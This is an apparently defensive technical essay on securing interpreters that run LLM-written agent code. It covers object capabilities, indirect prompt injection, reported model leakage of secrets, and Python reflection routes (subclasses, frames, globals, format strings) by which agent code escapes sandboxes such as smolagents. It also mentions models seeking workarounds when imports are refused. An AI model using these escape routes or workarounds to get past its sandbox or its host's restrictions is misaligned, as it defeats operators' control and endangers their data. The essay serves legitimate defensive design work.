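# Host bindings as the trusted computing base of interpreters for agent code

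## What host bindings are and why they must be trusted

A host binding is a function, object, module or value that an application, called the host, makes available under some name to a program running in an interpreter inside it. The host holds the real files, credentials, network connections and libraries. The program here is agent code, which is written by a language model acting as someone's agent and runs without a person reading it first. The interpreter itself gives no access to files or network sockets, so agent code can affect the outside world only through the bindings.

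A binding can be plain data, an object with attributes and methods, or a host function, which agent code calls and which runs in the host with the host's authority. A host function that looks up the price of one product can do little harm, but one that takes any file name and returns the file's contents lets agent code read every file the host can read.

### Why agents write code, and why nobody should trust it

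Most agents begin with tool calling. The model names one function and fills in its arguments, the host runs it and returns the result, and the model picks the next function. Each step that depends on an earlier result requires another pass through the model. Pydantic, the company that develops an interpreter for agent code called Monty, compared tool calling with code on a small request to compare the weather in London and Paris using three tools. Tool calling took four passes through the model, 12.2 seconds and 4,100 input tokens. Writing one Python program that called the same three functions took two passes, 9.1 seconds and 3,300 input tokens, and the cost fell from 1.9 cents to 1.7. The saving is modest, as Pydantic acknowledges, but it grows with the number of steps.

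Agents also seem to work about as well when they write programs as when they make tool calls. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models handle simulated customer-service cases both ways, writing the programs in Scala. The models solved between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points more of the cases with programs. On a set of real software bugs, the one model tested did slightly worse with programs, solving 41.7% against 43.3%. The researchers attribute the gains to typed results and helpful compiler errors, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of code itself, but agents didn't do much worse with code in either test.

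The host takes on a different risk, because it now executes code from a model that may have read hostile text. An attacker can plant instructions in a web page, an email or a project's documentation. The agent fetches the text while working, and the model treats the instructions as its own. This is called indirect prompt injection. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, therefore classes the model as an "untrusted code generator" and tells operators to assume that it may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

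Models differ in how well their own judgment protects the host. Odersky and colleagues gave agents a project containing secret keys and documents, and in eleven of the tasks the user tried to extract the secrets. Without other protection, MiniMax M2.5 leaked them in eight of the eleven and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two. When the secrets were held in a container whose rules the compiler enforced, neither model leaked anything in these tasks or in 120 others with planted instructions. People who write bindings should therefore assume that agents will eventually submit any program the language can express.

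### Ambient authority, object capabilities and the trusted computing base

Ambient authority is the power that code has merely by running in a process. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) gives the example of the Unix call that opens a file. The caller presents no credential, and whether the call succeeds depends on the account the process runs under. In ordinary Python, any line of a program can likewise import a file module and open any file the user could.

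An object capability is a reference that both names an object and confers the right to use it, and that code cannot forge. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* compares two Unix commands that show how a capability differs from a name. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives `cp` two strings, and `cp` needs the user's whole authority over the file system to turn them into files. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes them to `cat`, which needs no other authority for the job, although Unix gives it the rest of the user's authority anyway. Someone writing a binding can likewise provide a host function that accepts a path, as `cp` does, or a binding that stands for one particular open file, like those the shell passes to `cat`.

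The trusted computing base is all the code that must be correct for a security guarantee to hold. "Trusted" here means relied upon, whether or not the reliance is wise. Dehghantanha includes the model's weights and system prompt in the base, which is hard to reconcile with calling the model untrusted. Odersky and colleagues exclude the agent's model and assume it may cooperate fully with the attacker. The second choice is surely right for bindings, because there is little point in restricting the interpreter if the host's safety depends on the model's weights.

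### What agent code can reach

Object-capability security rests on the rule that code can get a reference to an object in only three ways: it starts with the reference, it creates the object, or it receives the reference from something that already has access to both the object and the code. (When agent code calls a function, the call gives the function access to the code by telling it where to return its result.) Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, summarizes this rule as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If agent code and the host's credentials are in separate groups of objects with no references between them, no program can connect the two groups. If an object connects them, as a host binding may, its behavior determines what can pass between them.

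The rule holds only where the language enforces it. Van Cutsem lists four conditions in *Object-capability security for JavaScript applications*: programs must not be able to turn numbers into pointers, objects must be able to keep references private, no powerful module or mutable global variable may be accessible to all code, and sharing a reference must be the only way to share authority.

Given such a language, a reviewer can in principle write down everything agent code could ever get hold of. Let *B* be the initial bindings, together with the values any program can make for itself (numbers, strings, lists, functions of its own). The reachable set *R* is the smallest set that satisfies all of the following:

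- *B* ⊆ *R*.
- Attribute read: if *x* ∈ *R* and the interpreter permits reading attribute *n* of *x*, then *x.n* ∈ *R*.
- Indexing: if *x*, *k* ∈ *R*, then *x*[*k*] ∈ *R*.
- Iteration: if *x* ∈ *R*, then every item that a loop over *x* yields is in *R*.
- Call: if *f*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ ∈ *R*, then every value that *f*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) can return is in *R*.
- Caught exception: if an operation on members of *R* can raise an exception that agent code can catch, the exception object is in *R*.

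"Smallest" means that the set contains only what a finite chain of permitted operations can reach from *B*. We can compute the set by starting with *B* and repeatedly applying every operation to everything found so far, adding the results each time, until nothing new turns up.

Calls need more care than the other operations, for two reasons. A call can change the host's state, so "can return" has to cover every state that some earlier sequence of calls could have produced. And if agent code passes one of its own functions to the host and the host calls it, the arguments of that call also belong to *R*. *Automated Analysis of Security-Critical JavaScript APIs*, by Taly, Erlingsson and colleagues, gives a small example where both matter. A web page keeps a log in an array and offers untrusted code two methods, one that appends an entry and one that stores an entry at a given position. Neither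 method returns the array. But the second accepts any name as the position, where its author expected a number, so untrusted code can overwrite one of the array's own methods and receive the array itself on a later call. Requiring a number prevents this. A reviewer reading either method alone would probably have approved it, which is why Taly and colleagues built a tool to compute an overestimate of *R*. The tool models the attacker as a set of logical rules whose consequences cover every possible call to every method.

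*R* does not shrink by itself either. *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems* (2019) notes that a capability stays valid for the whole run of the program. A reference that escapes therefore stays usable until the program ends, unless someone planned a way to disable the object behind it.

### A graph of four objects

A hypothetical host has four objects. `report` holds last quarter's sales figures, `loader` read the report from disk, `files` is the host's file-system object, and `vault` holds the password to the company database. The developer wants agent code to summarise the figures, so they bind only `report`. But the class behind `report` records where each report came from in an attribute that another part of the application uses to refresh the figures.

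```
report  --  .title   -->  "Third quarter"
report  --  .loader  -->  loader
loader  --  .files   -->  files
files   --  .open()  -->  any file the host process may open
vault                     (no arrow leads here)
```

If we ignore plain strings and numbers, *B* contains only `report`. One attribute read adds `loader`, and another adds `files`. Calls to `files.open` then add every file that the host process may open, after which the set stops growing. Agent code can therefore get from a sales report to any of these files with two ordinary attribute reads and a call. No line of code explicitly grants it access to files, and a reviewer who checks the list of bindings will find only one item, which looks harmless.

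Although `vault` stays outside *R*, agent code can still read the database password if it is also stored in a configuration file. Miller distinguishes permission, which is direct access to an object, from authority, which covers every effect that code can bring about, including through calls to other objects. *R* lists only what agent code can hold. To bound the code's authority, a reviewer has to determine what every callable member of *R* does in the worst case, with any arguments *R* can supply. Miller calls an analysis of permissions alone unsafe because it misses indirect access.

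The same distinction also suggests a fix. Suppose the developer hides the `loader` attribute and gives `report` a `refresh` method that uses the loader internally. *R* now contains the report, its figures and that method. Agent code can make the host reread one particular file, but it holds no reference to `loader` or `files`. Van Cutsem's running example in *Designing “least-authority” JavaScript apps* has the same structure, with a log object that keeps its reference to the host's file system private. He adds that the objects given to untrusted code must be immutable, or that code can replace their methods. The fix also assumes that agent code cannot look inside `refresh` for the references it uses, but unmodified Python offers several ways to do this.

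### Two separate guarantees

The interpreter worked correctly in that example, and every step on the way to the disk used an operation it offers on purpose. Safety therefore requires two guarantees from different people. The interpreter's developers can promise that agent code reaches nothing outside *R*, but only the people who write the bindings can make what is inside *R* safe.

Miller calls the first guarantee loader isolation. Whoever loads a piece of code supplies a map from names to references, and every free name in the code gets its meaning only from that map. The loading program can then withhold any permission by leaving it out. A system breaks the guarantee when it honours what Miller calls magic names, which give access to authority outside the map. His example is Java, where loaded code can use certain system classes whatever the map contains, and some of those classes carry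 real power. *LACUNA* (2026), which deals with model-written code inserted into a larger program, applies the same principle through the compiler, using the variables in scope at the point of insertion as the agent's permission set.

Sandboxed code in Monty can reach only what the host hands over, apart from the system clock and a random seed, both of which the host can switch off. On the second guarantee, Pydantic's *Security Model* for Monty warns, "It cannot guarantee that what you handed it is safe." A developer who writes a host function that reads any path or fetches any URL passed to it has given the sandboxed code unrestricted access to files or the network. The interpreter cannot detect this, because calling such a function with a string is valid.

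A strong type system can do part of the second job. In the Scala system of Odersky and colleagues, secret data arrives in a container that accepts only functions the compiler has shown to have no side effects, so a program that tries to send the secret somewhere fails to compile. But the container belongs to a hand-written library that everyone has to trust, and when agent code starts an external program, protection depends on a list of approved commands. Types leave less for people to get right by hand, but what is left is still the bindings.

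### What has to be correct

A fault in any of five parts can put something in *R* that should not be there, or attach an unintended effect to something that belongs there. A live reference leads to the host's actual object, not a copy or stand-in. A wrapper is an object that stands in front of a host object and passes on only permitted operations.

| Part | What it has to get right | What a fault does |
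|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Performs only the permitted operations and looks up names only in the supplied bindings | Enlarges *R* for every host that uses the interpreter |
| Value conversion | Copies data, and passes a live reference only where the author intended one | Turns a value into a way into the host |
| Wrappers | Pass on only the chosen members, and copy or wrap whatever those members return | Exposes the object behind the wrapper |
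| Host functions | Check arguments as hostile input; return and raise nothing beyond what the task needs | Lets agent code steer the host's authority |
| Libraries they call | Behave as the binding's author believes, even on hostile arguments | Gives a safe-looking function an unsafe effect |

The first guarantee depends on the evaluator, and the second depends on the wrappers, host functions and libraries. Both depend on value conversion, since the interpreter usually supplies the conversion code and the host decides what passes through it. Conversion must also withstand attacks from the interpreter's side. Pydantic has the host treat every message from the process that runs Monty as untrusted input, because an attacker could have taken over that process.

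Evaluators get more scrutiny than bindings. Many hosts share one evaluator, and many people try to break it, while bindings tend to be written separately for each host. Odersky and colleagues report that the reusable part of their library is about 1,000 lines and that each new domain, such as airline bookings, needs a few hundred more. Taly and colleagues complained in 2011 that researchers had worked on sandboxes but hardly at all on the interfaces that hosts expose through them.

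Host functions also have a weakness that wrappers in a pure object-capability language do not. In Miller's setting, a wrapper is an ordinary object that holds only the references its maker gave it, so a bug in it can leak only those references. A host function written in ordinary Python or Rust runs with the full authority of the host process, so a bug in a function that fetches the weather can expose the database password.

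## Interpreters in Python that share objects with the host

The easiest way to run agent code under restrictions is to write the interpreter in Python and run it inside the host's Python process. The host functions that agent code calls are then the same function objects the rest of the application uses, and the values they return are ordinary Python objects in the host's memory. Nobody has to write conversion code, and agents can use large libraries such as NumPy directly. The drawback is that almost every value agent code touches is a live reference to a host object.

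### One expression, step by step

Suppose a host binds one function, `find_order`, and agent code evaluates `find_order("A17").total`. The interpreter first parses the text into a syntax tree using `ast`, a module in Python's standard library. Each node in the tree stands for one operation.

```
Attribute  .total
  Call
    Name      find_order
    Constant  "A17"
```

Before any values exist, the interpreter can reject a program for the kinds of node it contains, such as import statements. If it accepts the program, it walks the tree from the top, evaluating the nodes inside each node before finishing that node. A walker that handles only these four kinds of node fits in a few lines.

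```python
def evaluate(node, bindings):
    if isinstance(node, ast.Constant):
        return node.value
    if isinstance(node, ast.Name):
        return bindings[node.id]          # A: does this name exist?
    if isinstance(node, ast.Call):
        function = evaluate(node.func, bindings)
        arguments = [evaluate(a, bindings) for a in node.args]
        # B: may this function run with these arguments?
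        result = function(*arguments)
        return result                     # C: may agent code hold this?
    if isinstance(node, ast.Attribute):
        owner = evaluate(node.value, bindings)
        # D: may agent code read this attribute of this object?
        value = getattr(owner, node.attr)
        return value                      # E: may agent code hold this?
    raise NotImplementedError(type(node).__name__)
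```

Looking up `find_order` yields a live reference to the host's function. The constant yields a string, which is plain data but also a real Python string with all of a string's methods. When the walker calls `find_order`, CPython, the standard implementation of Python, runs the function's body with the host's authority, and the walker can't monitor the execution until the function returns. The returned value is also a live reference. It may refer to the order object in the host's cache, in which case any change agent code made to it would also change the host's data. Finally, the walker reads `total`. If the order's class computes its total on demand, this read runs host code as well.

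The comments mark where checks can go. The lookup at A already acts as a check because it fails for any name the host did not bind. The other four places have no checks, so `getattr` reads whatever Python itself would read. The attribute rule for the reachable set *R* therefore applies without exception, and *R* grows to include most of the process.

Even a walker with all five checks cannot check operations that don't appear as nodes in the tree. When agent code passes a function to Python's built-in `sorted`, CPython calls that function many times inside a single call node, and the check at C applies only to the finished list.

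### Where Python objects lead

Reflection is the set of language features that let a program inspect and traverse the internals of objects, functions and running code. Python has many of these features, and debuggers and test frameworks depend on them.

Every object refers to its type, and a type refers to its parent classes and can list its subclasses. All classes descend from `object`, so code that reaches `object` can find the classes loaded in the process, including those that open files or start programs. A function refers to the global variables of its module, because it needs them to run. These usually include imported modules and sometimes a password. A method also refers to the object it belongs to, so moving a file loader behind a `refresh` method doesn't hide the loader from code that can inspect the method.

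Python also keeps a frame for each active call. The frame records the call's local and global variables and points to the caller's frame. An interpreter written in Python and the host code that started it both run in such frames. A caught exception has a traceback that refers to the frames the exception passed through.

String formatting is a second way of reading attributes. If a program calls `"{x.total}".format(x=order)`, Python reads the order's `total`. The walker processes this as a method call with an order as its argument. The attribute name is inside the text, which a check at D doesn't examine. Python's newer f-strings don't have this problem, because the parser turns the part in braces into ordinary nodes.

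| Route | What agent code would gain | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Object to its type, type to related classes | Classes the host never bound | Refuse the attributes; replace `type()` with a version that returns a stand-in |
| Function or method to its globals or owner | The host module's variables and imports | Let agent code call functions but not inspect them |
| Exception or generator to frames | Variables of the host's running functions | Refuse frame and traceback attributes; pass on errors as plain text |
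| Module to the modules it imported | Modules missing from the import list | Check every module that an attribute read yields, as well as import statements |
| Format string to attributes | Anything the check at D refuses | Refuse attribute reads in format strings, or apply the check at D to them |
| Built-ins that read attributes, such as `getattr` | Anything the check at D refuses | Supply a version that applies the check at D |

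Many interpreters block access to any attribute whose name starts with an underscore. This rule blocks many of the entries in the table, because Python marks most internals that way. It misses `tb_frame`, which leads from a traceback to a frame, and `f_globals`, which leads from a frame to global variables. It also misses any module that another module imported under its ordinary name.

### Earlier sandboxes in Python

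Python's own developers tried restricted execution first and later withdrew it. The standard library once had a module, `rexec`, that ran code with a reduced set of built-in functions, and a companion, `Bastion`, that wrapped objects. Code in restricted mode could not read a function's globals or an object's attribute dictionary, according to Python's *Restricted Execution*, so the designers knew about at least some of these routes. For built-in functions, they used a deny-list that blocked `open`, `reload` and `__import__` and exposed everything else. The reason given in Python's *rexec* is that "by far the majority of built-in functions are harmless".

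Python later gained new-style classes, which let a program take the type of an object it already held and call it to make a new object. In *recec & Bastion*, an exchange on a Python mailing list, one participant explains that restricted code could use this to get around its read-only restriction on files. The built-in `type` had been harmless when the designers wrote their list, but it became dangerous without any change to `rexec`. In January 2003 Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, disabled `Bastion` with a commit that made it raise an error with the message that the code was not secure in Python 2.2 and 2.3. Python 3 dropped `rexec`.

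In 2010 Victor Stinner, a Python core developer, tried again with pysandbox. Nick Coghlan (2013), another core developer, recalled that the project began as an attempt to prove the sceptics wrong. Stinner (2011) explained in *Python jails* that pysandbox controlled access to built-in functions with an allow-list, which exposes only what it names, and to object attributes with a deny-list.

*The pysandbox project is broken* (Stinner, 2013) describes how the sandbox's list of blocked features grew. Three months after the first release, someone found that sandboxed code could alter the dictionary of built-in functions. Stinner blocked the operations that allowed this, but another dictionary method had the same effect. In 2013, a security challenge exposed two more holes in less than a day. One let sandboxed code reach the trusted code's global variables through frames. The other let it read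 files on disk through the built-in `compile`, whose error messages quote source lines.

The `compile` hole convinced Stinner that the design could not work. Blocking `open` achieves little if some unrelated function also reads files, and a reviewer would have to audit the Python core to rule that out. Two of its directories alone held more than 126,000 lines of C. The restrictions had also made the sandbox nearly useless, since programs couldn't delete a dictionary entry and the host couldn't pass its own objects in. Stinner advised putting the whole Python process in an external sandbox. PyPy, another implementation of Python, offered a similar approach. It ran the program in a separate process that sent every input and output request through a pipe to a trusted program, which decided what to allow.

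RestrictedPython, a library that grew out of the web server Zope, rewrites the program before Python compiles it. Reading `order.total` becomes a call to a guard function with the object and the name as arguments, and names that begin with an underscore are rejected. The host supplies the guard, so the guard is one of the bindings that must be correct. A host that supplies plain `getattr` loses most of the protection. safepython, an executor from the company Answer.AI, also compiles agent code through a transformer and installs a hook for attribute reads.

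This history partly applies to a tree walker. Pysandbox let CPython execute the program and tried to remove the dangerous things around it, while a walker has to implement an operation before agent code can use it. That is an improvement, but the functions a walker calls belong to the same body of code that Stinner gave up on auditing, and they receive the same live objects.

### Three interpreters for agent code

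The company Hugging Face publishes smolagents, a library for agents that write Python. Its local executor is a tree walker like the one sketched above. According to Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, written for an early 2025 version, the executor raises an error on any operation it does not define, caps the number of operations, and refuses imports that are not on a list, which the host can extend. Hugging Face warns there that an innocent-looking package can give access to a dangerous one, as `random` does to the operating-system module `os`, so the executor also has to check any module that code reaches by reading an attribute.

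Smolagents added these checks in stages. According to release notes reproduced in Safety's *Smolagents*, version 1.10.0 began inspecting returned values for dangerous built-ins and modules. Version 1.11.0 forbade every module that the host had not authorised, along with attributes whose names begin and end with double underscores ("dunder" attributes). Both changes moved from a deny-list towards an allow-list.

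Version 1.13.0 partly reversed the earlier change. The maintainers debated whether authorising a package such as NumPy should give agent code all its subpackages except those on a blocklist, or whether the host should have to name each subpackage. They described naming each one as safer, but chose the blocklist, which they called "much more practical". The question was evidently not settled, because the next release introduced import patterns with a star, according to NewReleases, a site that copies release notes.

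An import list also gives only coarse control. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Smolagents package* includes a 2026 report that agent code could use the `requests` module to make the host contact servers chosen by an attacker, and Snyk lists no fixed version. But `requests` exists to make network requests, so a host that authorises it has bound the network, and even a perfect evaluator would not prevent this. NCC Group's *Autonomous AI agents a hidden risk in insecure smolagents CodeAgent usage* advises against extending the import list at all. It recommends limiting agent code to logic, arithmetic, text handling and calls to tools, and having developers write a constrained tool for each service the agent needs.

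agex, an open-source framework for agents that write Python, starts from the allow-list. Agent code can import only modules that the host has registered and can read only attributes that the host has listed. It also replaces the built-ins that would bypass the list. As agex's *Security Model* explains, `type()` returns a stand-in that works in type comparisons but refuses to list subclasses or parents, and `format()` accepts simple names and rejects attribute reads. Even `dir()` and `help()` show only the listed members. In a mode called Versioned state, agex also serialises data at the boundary of each task, so that agent code gets copies and no live references to the host's data.

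In agex, programs can still call the stand-in for a type to construct a new object. This is harmless for integers, but when a constructor takes a path or a network address, it gives programs the same ability that made `rexec` insecure. If such objects are registered with agex, a reviewer should confirm that the stand-in blocks these calls.

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, is also a tree walker over a restricted Python, but it addresses a different problem by attaching to each value a record of where it came from and who may read it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. The program fetches the email, has a second model extract the address, and calls `send_email`. The interpreter marks the address as untrusted because it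 comes from an email, which anyone could have written. The policy for `send_email` allows only trusted recipients, so the call at B in the sketch either stops or waits for the user's approval.

Google DeepMind's researchers call these records capabilities. A record describes a value, and holding the value gives no right to do anything with it, so these are not object capabilities.

CaMeL relies on assumptions that the other two designs do not make. The model that writes the program sees the user's request but never the emails or web pages, so an attacker can use hostile text to corrupt the data but should not be able to write the code. The code its interpreter runs should therefore be much less hostile than agent code in general, at least as long as the user is honest. The interpreter must still carry the records through every operation, because any route that returned a bare value would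 erase that value's history. The published code does not guarantee this. SourcePulse's *camel-prompt-injection*, a summary of the repository, lists warnings that the interpreter may contain bugs and may not be secure, and that nobody plans to fix them.

The tools are ordinary functions, and the interpreter cannot follow data through their bodies. If a tool saved an attacker's text and later returned it from what looked like a trusted source, the tracking would fail unless someone had labelled the tool's output correctly. CaMeL also relies on users to write and maintain the policies, which the paper describes as a limitation. Willison worries that people who have to approve many actions will end up approving all of them.

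### Two flaws in the smolagents executor

CVE-2025-5120, a publicly reported security flaw, let agent code run arbitrary code on the host through modules and functions that the executor allowed. OSV's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists version 1.14.0 as affected and 1.17.0 as fixed. GitLab's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026), a later entry for the same flaw, list all versions before 1.17.0 as affected. A scanner that used only the first record would therefore not flag 1.15.0 or 1.16.0.

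Miggo's *CVE-2025-5120*, a security vendor's reading of the fix, identifies two mistakes. When agent code named a powerful built-in such as `getattr`, the executor returned the original function, which could fetch modules the import list was meant to block. The executor also checked only the final value of an expression, so an expression that ended in a harmless list passed even if one built-in had called another along the way, as described above for `sorted`. The maintainers removed that check and wrapped the functions in code that checks the result of every call, regardless of the caller. Their release notes, copied by NewReleases, describe the change as preventing indirect access to submodules through attributes.

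Assessors scored the flaw at 7.6, 9.9 and 10 out of 10 for severity. The scores differ partly because the assessors disagreed about whether an attack needs a user to do something, and partly because they disagreed about whether the damage spreads beyond the faulty component into something it was supposed to protect. The two higher scores are based on the damage spreading, and the lowest is based on it staying within the component. In effect, the assessors disagreed about whether the executor had been a security boundary.

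The second flaw, CVE-2025-9959, affected every version before 1.21.0 and scored 7.6. OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) attributes it to incomplete validation of dunder attributes, and notes that an attacker needs prompt injection to get the agent to write the malicious code. Version 1.11.0 had already forbidden those attributes by default, but according to Aikido (2025), code could still reach some dunder methods, including ones that list a class's subclasses and ones that read attributes directly. The fix blocks calls to dunder methods unless they are on an allow-list.

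In March 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-4963 Detail* recorded the repair as incomplete in a development version of 1.25.0, with a score of 5.3 and a public exploit. The entry names the evaluator's functions for calls, `with` statements and assignments such as `x += y`. Python carries out the last two by looking up dunder methods on the object, so the evaluator may have been making reads for the program that it would have blocked if the program had written them explicitly. This is a guess from the function names, but these lookups are a sensible thing for anyone who maintains a walker to check.

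Hugging Face has changed how it describes the executor. For version 1.25.0, the reference page *Python code executors* said that restricted imports and built-ins made the executor "suitable for running untrusted code", while the smolagents project description said it was not a security sandbox. For version 1.26.0, the reference page drops the claim of suitability and tells readers to use a remote executor for untrusted code. The project description now calls the local executor's protections "best-effort mitigations only" and tells developers not to run untrusted code in it.

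### Protection against accidents

Most people who build these interpreters now defend them as protection against mistakes. agex's developer calls the design "a walled garden, not a fortress" and says it is no substitute for a virtual machine for fully untrusted code. In a Hugging Face post, a smolagents maintainer introduced the early checks on returned values as a way to reduce accidental harm and warned that local execution is never completely safe.

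The case for these interpreters is sound as a defense against a model's mistakes. A model that makes a mistake writes ordinary Python, such as code that imports `os` and deletes the wrong folder or starts a loop that never ends. Import lists and operation caps stop those programs, and reaching the host's frames takes deliberate effort.

The evidence is thinner. Hugging Face reported in 2025 that it had used the executor on many tasks without observing any damage, but it did not say how many runs this covered or how it checked for damage. It also acknowledged that if the host authorises the image library Pillow, a program can fill the disk by saving thousands of images without breaking any of the executor's rules. A badly written program could do this as easily as a malicious one, so even protection against accidents depends on what the host binds.

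It is also hard to tell in advance which programs are accidents rather than attacks. An agent that reads web pages or email can become hostile from one step to the next through prompt injection. Hugging Face argued in 2025 that targeted attacks on the executor required a compromised model, which it considered unlikely, but it listed prompt injection among the dangers on the same page, and the record for CVE-2025-9959 lists prompt injection as the condition for the attack. A model may also try to get around a restriction without being hostile. smolagents returns execution logs to the model, which then writes another program, so a model whose import is refused may look for a workaround just to finish its task, and a capable model might find one.

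A more careful author could in principle build a walker that withstands hostile code. It would refuse every attribute not on a list, wrap every function it hands out, and give agent code only plain data and registered objects. But the author would have to get this right for every Python operation and every library the host binds, and repeat the work after each new Python release. In `rexec`, pysandbox and smolagents, competent people missed one escape route at a time, and Hugging Face, which develops smolagents, holds that no local Python sandbox can be completely secure. For now, developers should assume that hostile code will get out of a shared-object interpreter, and use one only where the whole process holds nothing worth protecting.

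The bindings need as much thought with an outer sandbox as without one. According to the 2025 guide from Hugging Face, its remote sandbox receives no secrets, so an agent inside it could not call other agents whose models needed credentials. The suggested workaround was to run the whole system in the sandbox and pass in an access token. The sandbox then protects the host's disk, but agent code runs in the same environment as the token.

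Values also have to be converted to cross the new boundary. GitLab lists a 2025 flaw in smolagents' remote executor, which decoded data in pickle, a Python format that can run code as it loads, so an attacker could execute code on the receiving machine. By default the remote executors now exchange only JSON, which carries data but not executable code. Interpreters that keep their own objects in separate memory can do much the same without leaving the process.

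## Interpreters in Rust that keep their own objects

Monty, which Pydantic wrote in Rust, runs Python programs without CPython. Rust's compiler rejects most programs that would misuse memory. Every string, list, function and class that agent code handles is a data structure in Monty's own memory, while the host's objects stay in the host's memory, normally in another process. Agent code therefore can't hold a live reference to a host object, so most of the checks that a tree walker needs on attribute reads are unnecessary.

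The drawback of keeping separate objects is that every value passed between the interpreter's memory and the host's must be converted. Agents also lose direct access to the libraries that made shared objects attractive. Pydantic's *Agent Sandboxes* explains that agent code in Monty cannot install third-party packages, so a program that needs NumPy has to call a host function that uses it.

### One host call, step by step

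Pydantic's *Host Functions* describes what happens when a host binds `find_order`, this time in a dictionary called `external_lookup`, and agent code evaluates `find_order("A17").total`.

1. Monty reads the name `find_order`, which the program never defined. It suspends the program and asks the host about the name.
2. The host finds a function under that name and tells Monty so. Monty creates a placeholder that holds the function's name.
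3. Monty reaches the call, suspends the program again, and sends the host the name and a copy of `"A17"`.
4. The host turns the argument into an ordinary Python string and runs the real function with its full authority.
5. The host converts the result into a form that Monty can represent. Monty builds its own object from it and resumes the program.

In this example, the fifth step fails because the function returns an order, an instance of a host class that Monty cannot represent. Agent code gets a `TypeError`, which it can catch. To make the call work, the developer has to return plain data, such as a dictionary with a `total` entry, or put the order in a wrapper that lists the attributes agent code may read. In the tree walker, the same function worked at once and gave agent code the whole order. Overlooking a return value causes an error in Monty but may cause a leak in the walker, which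 is much harder to notice.

The suspensions also let the host take control at every call to log it, ask a person to approve it, or save the suspended program to disk and continue the next day. If the host saves a program while still answering its call, restoring the program repeats the call, so a function that makes a payment could pay twice. Pydantic also warns that Monty doesn't authenticate saved programs and that a restored one can request host functions, so the host has to protect the files against tampering.

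One performance option weakens this control by letting agent code keep running while the host handles an asynchronous function call. It is on by default for workers on remote machines. By the time the host sees such a call, the program has continued past it, so the host can't stop the program at that point. A developer who wants a person to approve each action before the program continues should use the mode that suspends at every call.

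Unlike an object capability, the placeholder holds a name, which the host looks up at every call. If the host replaces the function listed under `find_order`, all existing placeholders call the new one. This makes it convenient to withdraw a function, but it also means that a developer who replaces a harmless test function with the real one gives the real one to any program that kept the placeholder.

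### Copies, stand-ins and refusals

| Value | Direction | What arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Number, text, list or dictionary | Either way | A copy |
| Host function | To agent code | A placeholder with its name |
| Host object without a wrapper | To agent code | Nothing; the conversion fails |
| Host object in a wrapper | To agent code | A stand-in with the members the host listed |
| Python module object | To agent code | Nothing; the host has to list the module's items one by one |
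| Instance of a class defined by agent code | To the host | A read-only stand-in |
| Built-in function such as `open` | To the host | A stand-in that names it, never the host's own `open` |
| Value with no counterpart, such as a compiled search pattern | To the host | Text that describes it |
| Cyclic or very deeply nested value | To the host | A truncated copy |

Pydantic refuses whole modules because they would also expose everything they import, which is how code in smolagents could reach `os` through `random`. Instead, a developer writes a dictionary of the items that agent code may use, and Monty presents it to that code as a module.

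The conversion to text happens silently. Pydantic's *Worker execution (monty subprocess, monty-pool, Monty/AsyncMonty)* points out that a host function can't distinguish a converted value from an identical string from agent code. This will mostly cause confusing bugs, but a host function that takes text should check the text's contents as well as its type.

According to Pydantic's *Host Objects*, agent code can set attributes only on its own copy of a wrapped object, so it can't alter the host's object that way. But when agent code returns the object, the host gets its original back, including the members that the wrapper hid. The same presumably happens when agent code passes the object to a host function, so the wrapper limits what agent code can do with the object directly but not what that function can do with it.

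Classes that agent code defines stay in Monty, along with their methods. This matters because Python can call a class's comparison methods implicitly when it compares two objects, sorts a list or searches a collection. In a shared-object interpreter, a host function that sorts a list from agent code may therefore run agent code during the sort. A hostile comparison method could return one answer when the host checks a value and another when the host uses it.

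With Monty, the host sorts or compares stand-ins that don't have agent code's methods, so it can't run those methods. Monty doesn't run ordering methods inside the interpreter either. Pydantic notes in its list of differences from CPython that if a class defines its own `<`, comparing two of its instances still raises an error. Functions that agent code defines reach the host as text, so the host can't call them by accident. A reviewer who computes the reachable set *R* therefore doesn't need to consider such calls from the host.

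### Where reflection stops

In Monty, Python's reflection features reach only Monty's own objects. An object's type gives access to classes in Monty's memory, and even a complete list of those classes would not include the ones loaded in the host process. The placeholder for a host function has no global variables to inspect, because the function and its module are in the host process. Format strings and `getattr` can reach only what an ordinary attribute read can. If the object is a wrapped host object, the host handles the read according to the wrapper's list.

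When a host function raises an exception, Monty receives the exception's type name and message and builds its own exception from them. The original frames and traceback also stay in the host. The message can still leak information. If a database library puts the connection string in its error text, agent code can catch the exception and read any password in the string.

The host does handle at least one reflective operation. A program can request the type hints of a host function, which state the argument types the function expects. The host evaluates the hints and returns built-in data types as types and everything else as text, so if a hint mentions one of the host's classes, agent code receives the class's name but no reference to it.

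This makes *R* much easier to work out. *R* contains only values that agent code could have made itself and whatever came in through the host's functions, wrapped objects, modules and mounted directories, or through the few system services that Monty provides, such as the clock. The sales report whose `loader` attribute led to the file system would not have entered the interpreter without a wrapper.

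Limited outside checks agree with this. Willison (2026), in *pydantic-monty investigation*, had the coding agent Claude Code examine a May release. It found that unsupported features and missing resources generally produced clean errors and did not escape into the host. One review by a model is weak evidence, and the Hack Monty contests were a much harder test of the same claim.

### Figma's earlier move

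Figma, which makes a browser-based design tool, faced the same choice in 2019, when it let outside developers write plugins in JavaScript. It first used the Realms shim, a library that gave each plugin its own global objects but ran it in the browser's ordinary JavaScript engine. Plugin objects and Figma's objects shared one heap, the memory where an engine keeps its objects, so a single leaked reference could break this isolation.

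Security researchers privately reported flaws in the shim, and Figma replaced it the same year with QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine written in C. Figma compiled QuickJS to WebAssembly, a program format that browsers run in a separate block of memory. Plugins ran slower than they had in the browser's own engine, but their objects now existed only inside QuickJS, and Figma had to deliberately pass in anything else.

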